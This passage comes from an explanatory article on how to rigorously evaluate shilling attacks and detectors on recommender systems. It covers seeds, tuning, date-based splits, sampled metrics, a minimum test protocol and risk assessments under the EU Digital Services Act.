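Said and colleagues note that the choice of random seed can change results meaningfully, yet most studies report a single run with no measure of variation. The main results tables in the RecAD and ShillingREC papers give only single values.

Researchers can use results from several seeds to calculate an interval for the difference between the attacked and clean models. Using the same seed for both models doesn't make their randomness identical, because adding users changes how the program uses its random numbers. The attack and the recommender should have separate seeds. Otherwise, readers can't tell whether a result varied because the attacker found different profiles or because the recommender trained differently.

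Poor tuning can make a victim model look either weak or strong. In the VAT experiments, users whose histories LightGCN fitted well were easier to attack, so an undertrained model may resist an attack only because it has learned little from any user's history. In the extreme case, a poor recommender that shows everyone the same ten popular films is very hard to manipulate in favour of an obscure one.

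Shehzad and colleagues criticise papers that give every model vectors of the same length for the sake of fairness, because the best length differs between models. They also cite a study that found models tuned on the test data in 37% of the papers it examined. An attack experiment should tune each model it attacks on separate validation data and report that model's accuracy before the attack, alongside the accuracy of a well-tuned simple method such as ItemKNN.

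### Time and sampled competitors

Random splits were the most common type reported in Said and Bellogín's sample, with 11 papers. They can put later interactions in the training data than in the test data. In an attack experiment, this can give the attacker ratings from after the attack is supposed to happen. For example, if the fake accounts are meant to go live in June but the attacker's data include ratings from July, a bandwagon attack could choose films that weren't yet popular in June.

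A test that splits the data by date avoids this. The attacker sees only data from before the attack, the fake interactions get realistic dates, and the researchers evaluate the recommendations on later activity. A detector can also look for sudden bursts of ratings, which a table without dates doesn't record.

Some experiments rank an item against a random sample of competitors to save time. In *On Sampled Metrics for Item Recommendation*, Krichene and Rendle (2020) showed that sampling can change which recommender appears best. Sampling can also make an attack appear successful when no user would see its effect.

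An attack on a catalogue of 3,706 films might lift a target film from 1,000th place to 300th in every user's ranking. The target's HR@10 over the full catalogue would be zero both before and after the attack. If each user's ranking included only the target and 100 randomly chosen films, about 27 of the 100 would outrank it before the attack and about eight afterwards. The sampled HR@10 would rise from almost zero to about 0.7.

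Attack tests should therefore rank the target against the full catalogue. If that is too slow for a recommender built on a language model, researchers should first select candidates with a realistic method and count the target as a miss whenever it isn't selected.

### A minimum protocol

The table gives a minimum protocol, with an invented example for testing a detector on MovieLens-1M.

| Element | Example |
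|---|---|
| Threat model | The attacker promotes one film, sees the ratings of 20% of users and knows the detector's code |
| Budget curve | 6, 15, 30, 60 and 120 fake accounts with up to 38 interactions each |
| Targets | 20 films, five from each quarter of the popularity ranking |
| Repeated runs | Five seeds, with 95% intervals that reflect variation across seeds and targets |
| Clean baselines | Recommendation accuracy and target HR@10 without an attack, with the detector on and off |
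| Attacks | Random, the strongest suitable published attack, and an adaptive attack designed to evade the detector |
| Defence measures | Precision and recall for fake accounts, target HR@10, and recommendation accuracy for genuine users |

The last row includes both kinds of evaluation that Wang and colleagues recommend. Precision and recall would not apply to a robust training method. The adaptive attack also needs a record of the attacker's effort, such as the number of detector runs and hours of computation.

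With five budgets, 20 targets, five seeds and three attacks, each with and without the detector, the example needs 3,000 trained models for one victim. On a dataset of 1.7 million interactions, Shehzad and colleagues report training times of 141 seconds for ItemKNN and 117,360 seconds, or nearly 33 hours, for KGIN. At those speeds, 3,000 runs one after another would take about five days for ItemKNN and 11 years for KGIN.

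Few academic teams could run the full design on a slow model. Others could run it on a fast model and test the slow one with fewer attack budgets and targets, while keeping the adaptive attack and repeated seeds. Using only one seed would save more time, but the team couldn't then tell a small effect from chance.

A careful conclusion from such a test might read, "With up to 60 accounts and knowledge of the detector's code, the strongest of three attacks raised HR@10 by 0.4 percentage points (95% interval 0.1 to 0.7)." This is more useful to a platform than a claim that the detector is robust, because the platform can compare the test's conditions with its own.

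### Risk assessments under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act, adopted in 2022, requires very large online platforms and search engines to assess the systemic risks of their services at least once a year, and before launching features likely to have a critical effect on those risks. The requirement applies to services that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and that the European Commission has designated.

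The systemic risks covered by the Act include the spread of illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, elections, public health and children. Platforms must consider how the design of their recommender systems influences these risks and analyse the role of intentional manipulation, including inauthentic use and automated exploitation of the service. A shilling attack with fake accounts fits that description well.

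However, not every shilling attack creates a systemic risk. A seller who uses fake accounts to promote an ordinary kettle cheats customers and competitors, but the harm may be too limited to be systemic. The same method could promote an unsafe toy that is illegal to sell, or a video with false medical advice. A platform would therefore need to choose its test targets by potential harm as well as popularity.

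The Act lists testing and adapting recommender systems among the measures platforms can take to reduce risks, so a test like the one above could reasonably form part of an assessment. But the Act doesn't prescribe a shilling test or set a maximum hit ratio. Results from RecAD on public film ratings would be weak evidence about a particular platform. The platform would have to test its own recommender on its own data, using budgets based on the fake accounts it has found and allowing for those it has missed.

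A successful attack would be good evidence of a weakness that the platform should address, but a failed one would be evidence only about the attacks and budgets tested. Neither result would measure harm, because a hit ratio counts how many people would have seen an item, not how many would have believed the medical advice or bought the toy.

Repeatability is useful here because the Act requires platforms to keep the documents behind each assessment for at least three years and to undergo independent audits at least once a year. If a platform stores the model, fake profiles and code from its test, and privacy rules allow it to keep the data too, an auditor can rerun the experiment. The auditor could also add an attack that the platform's own team hadn't tried.
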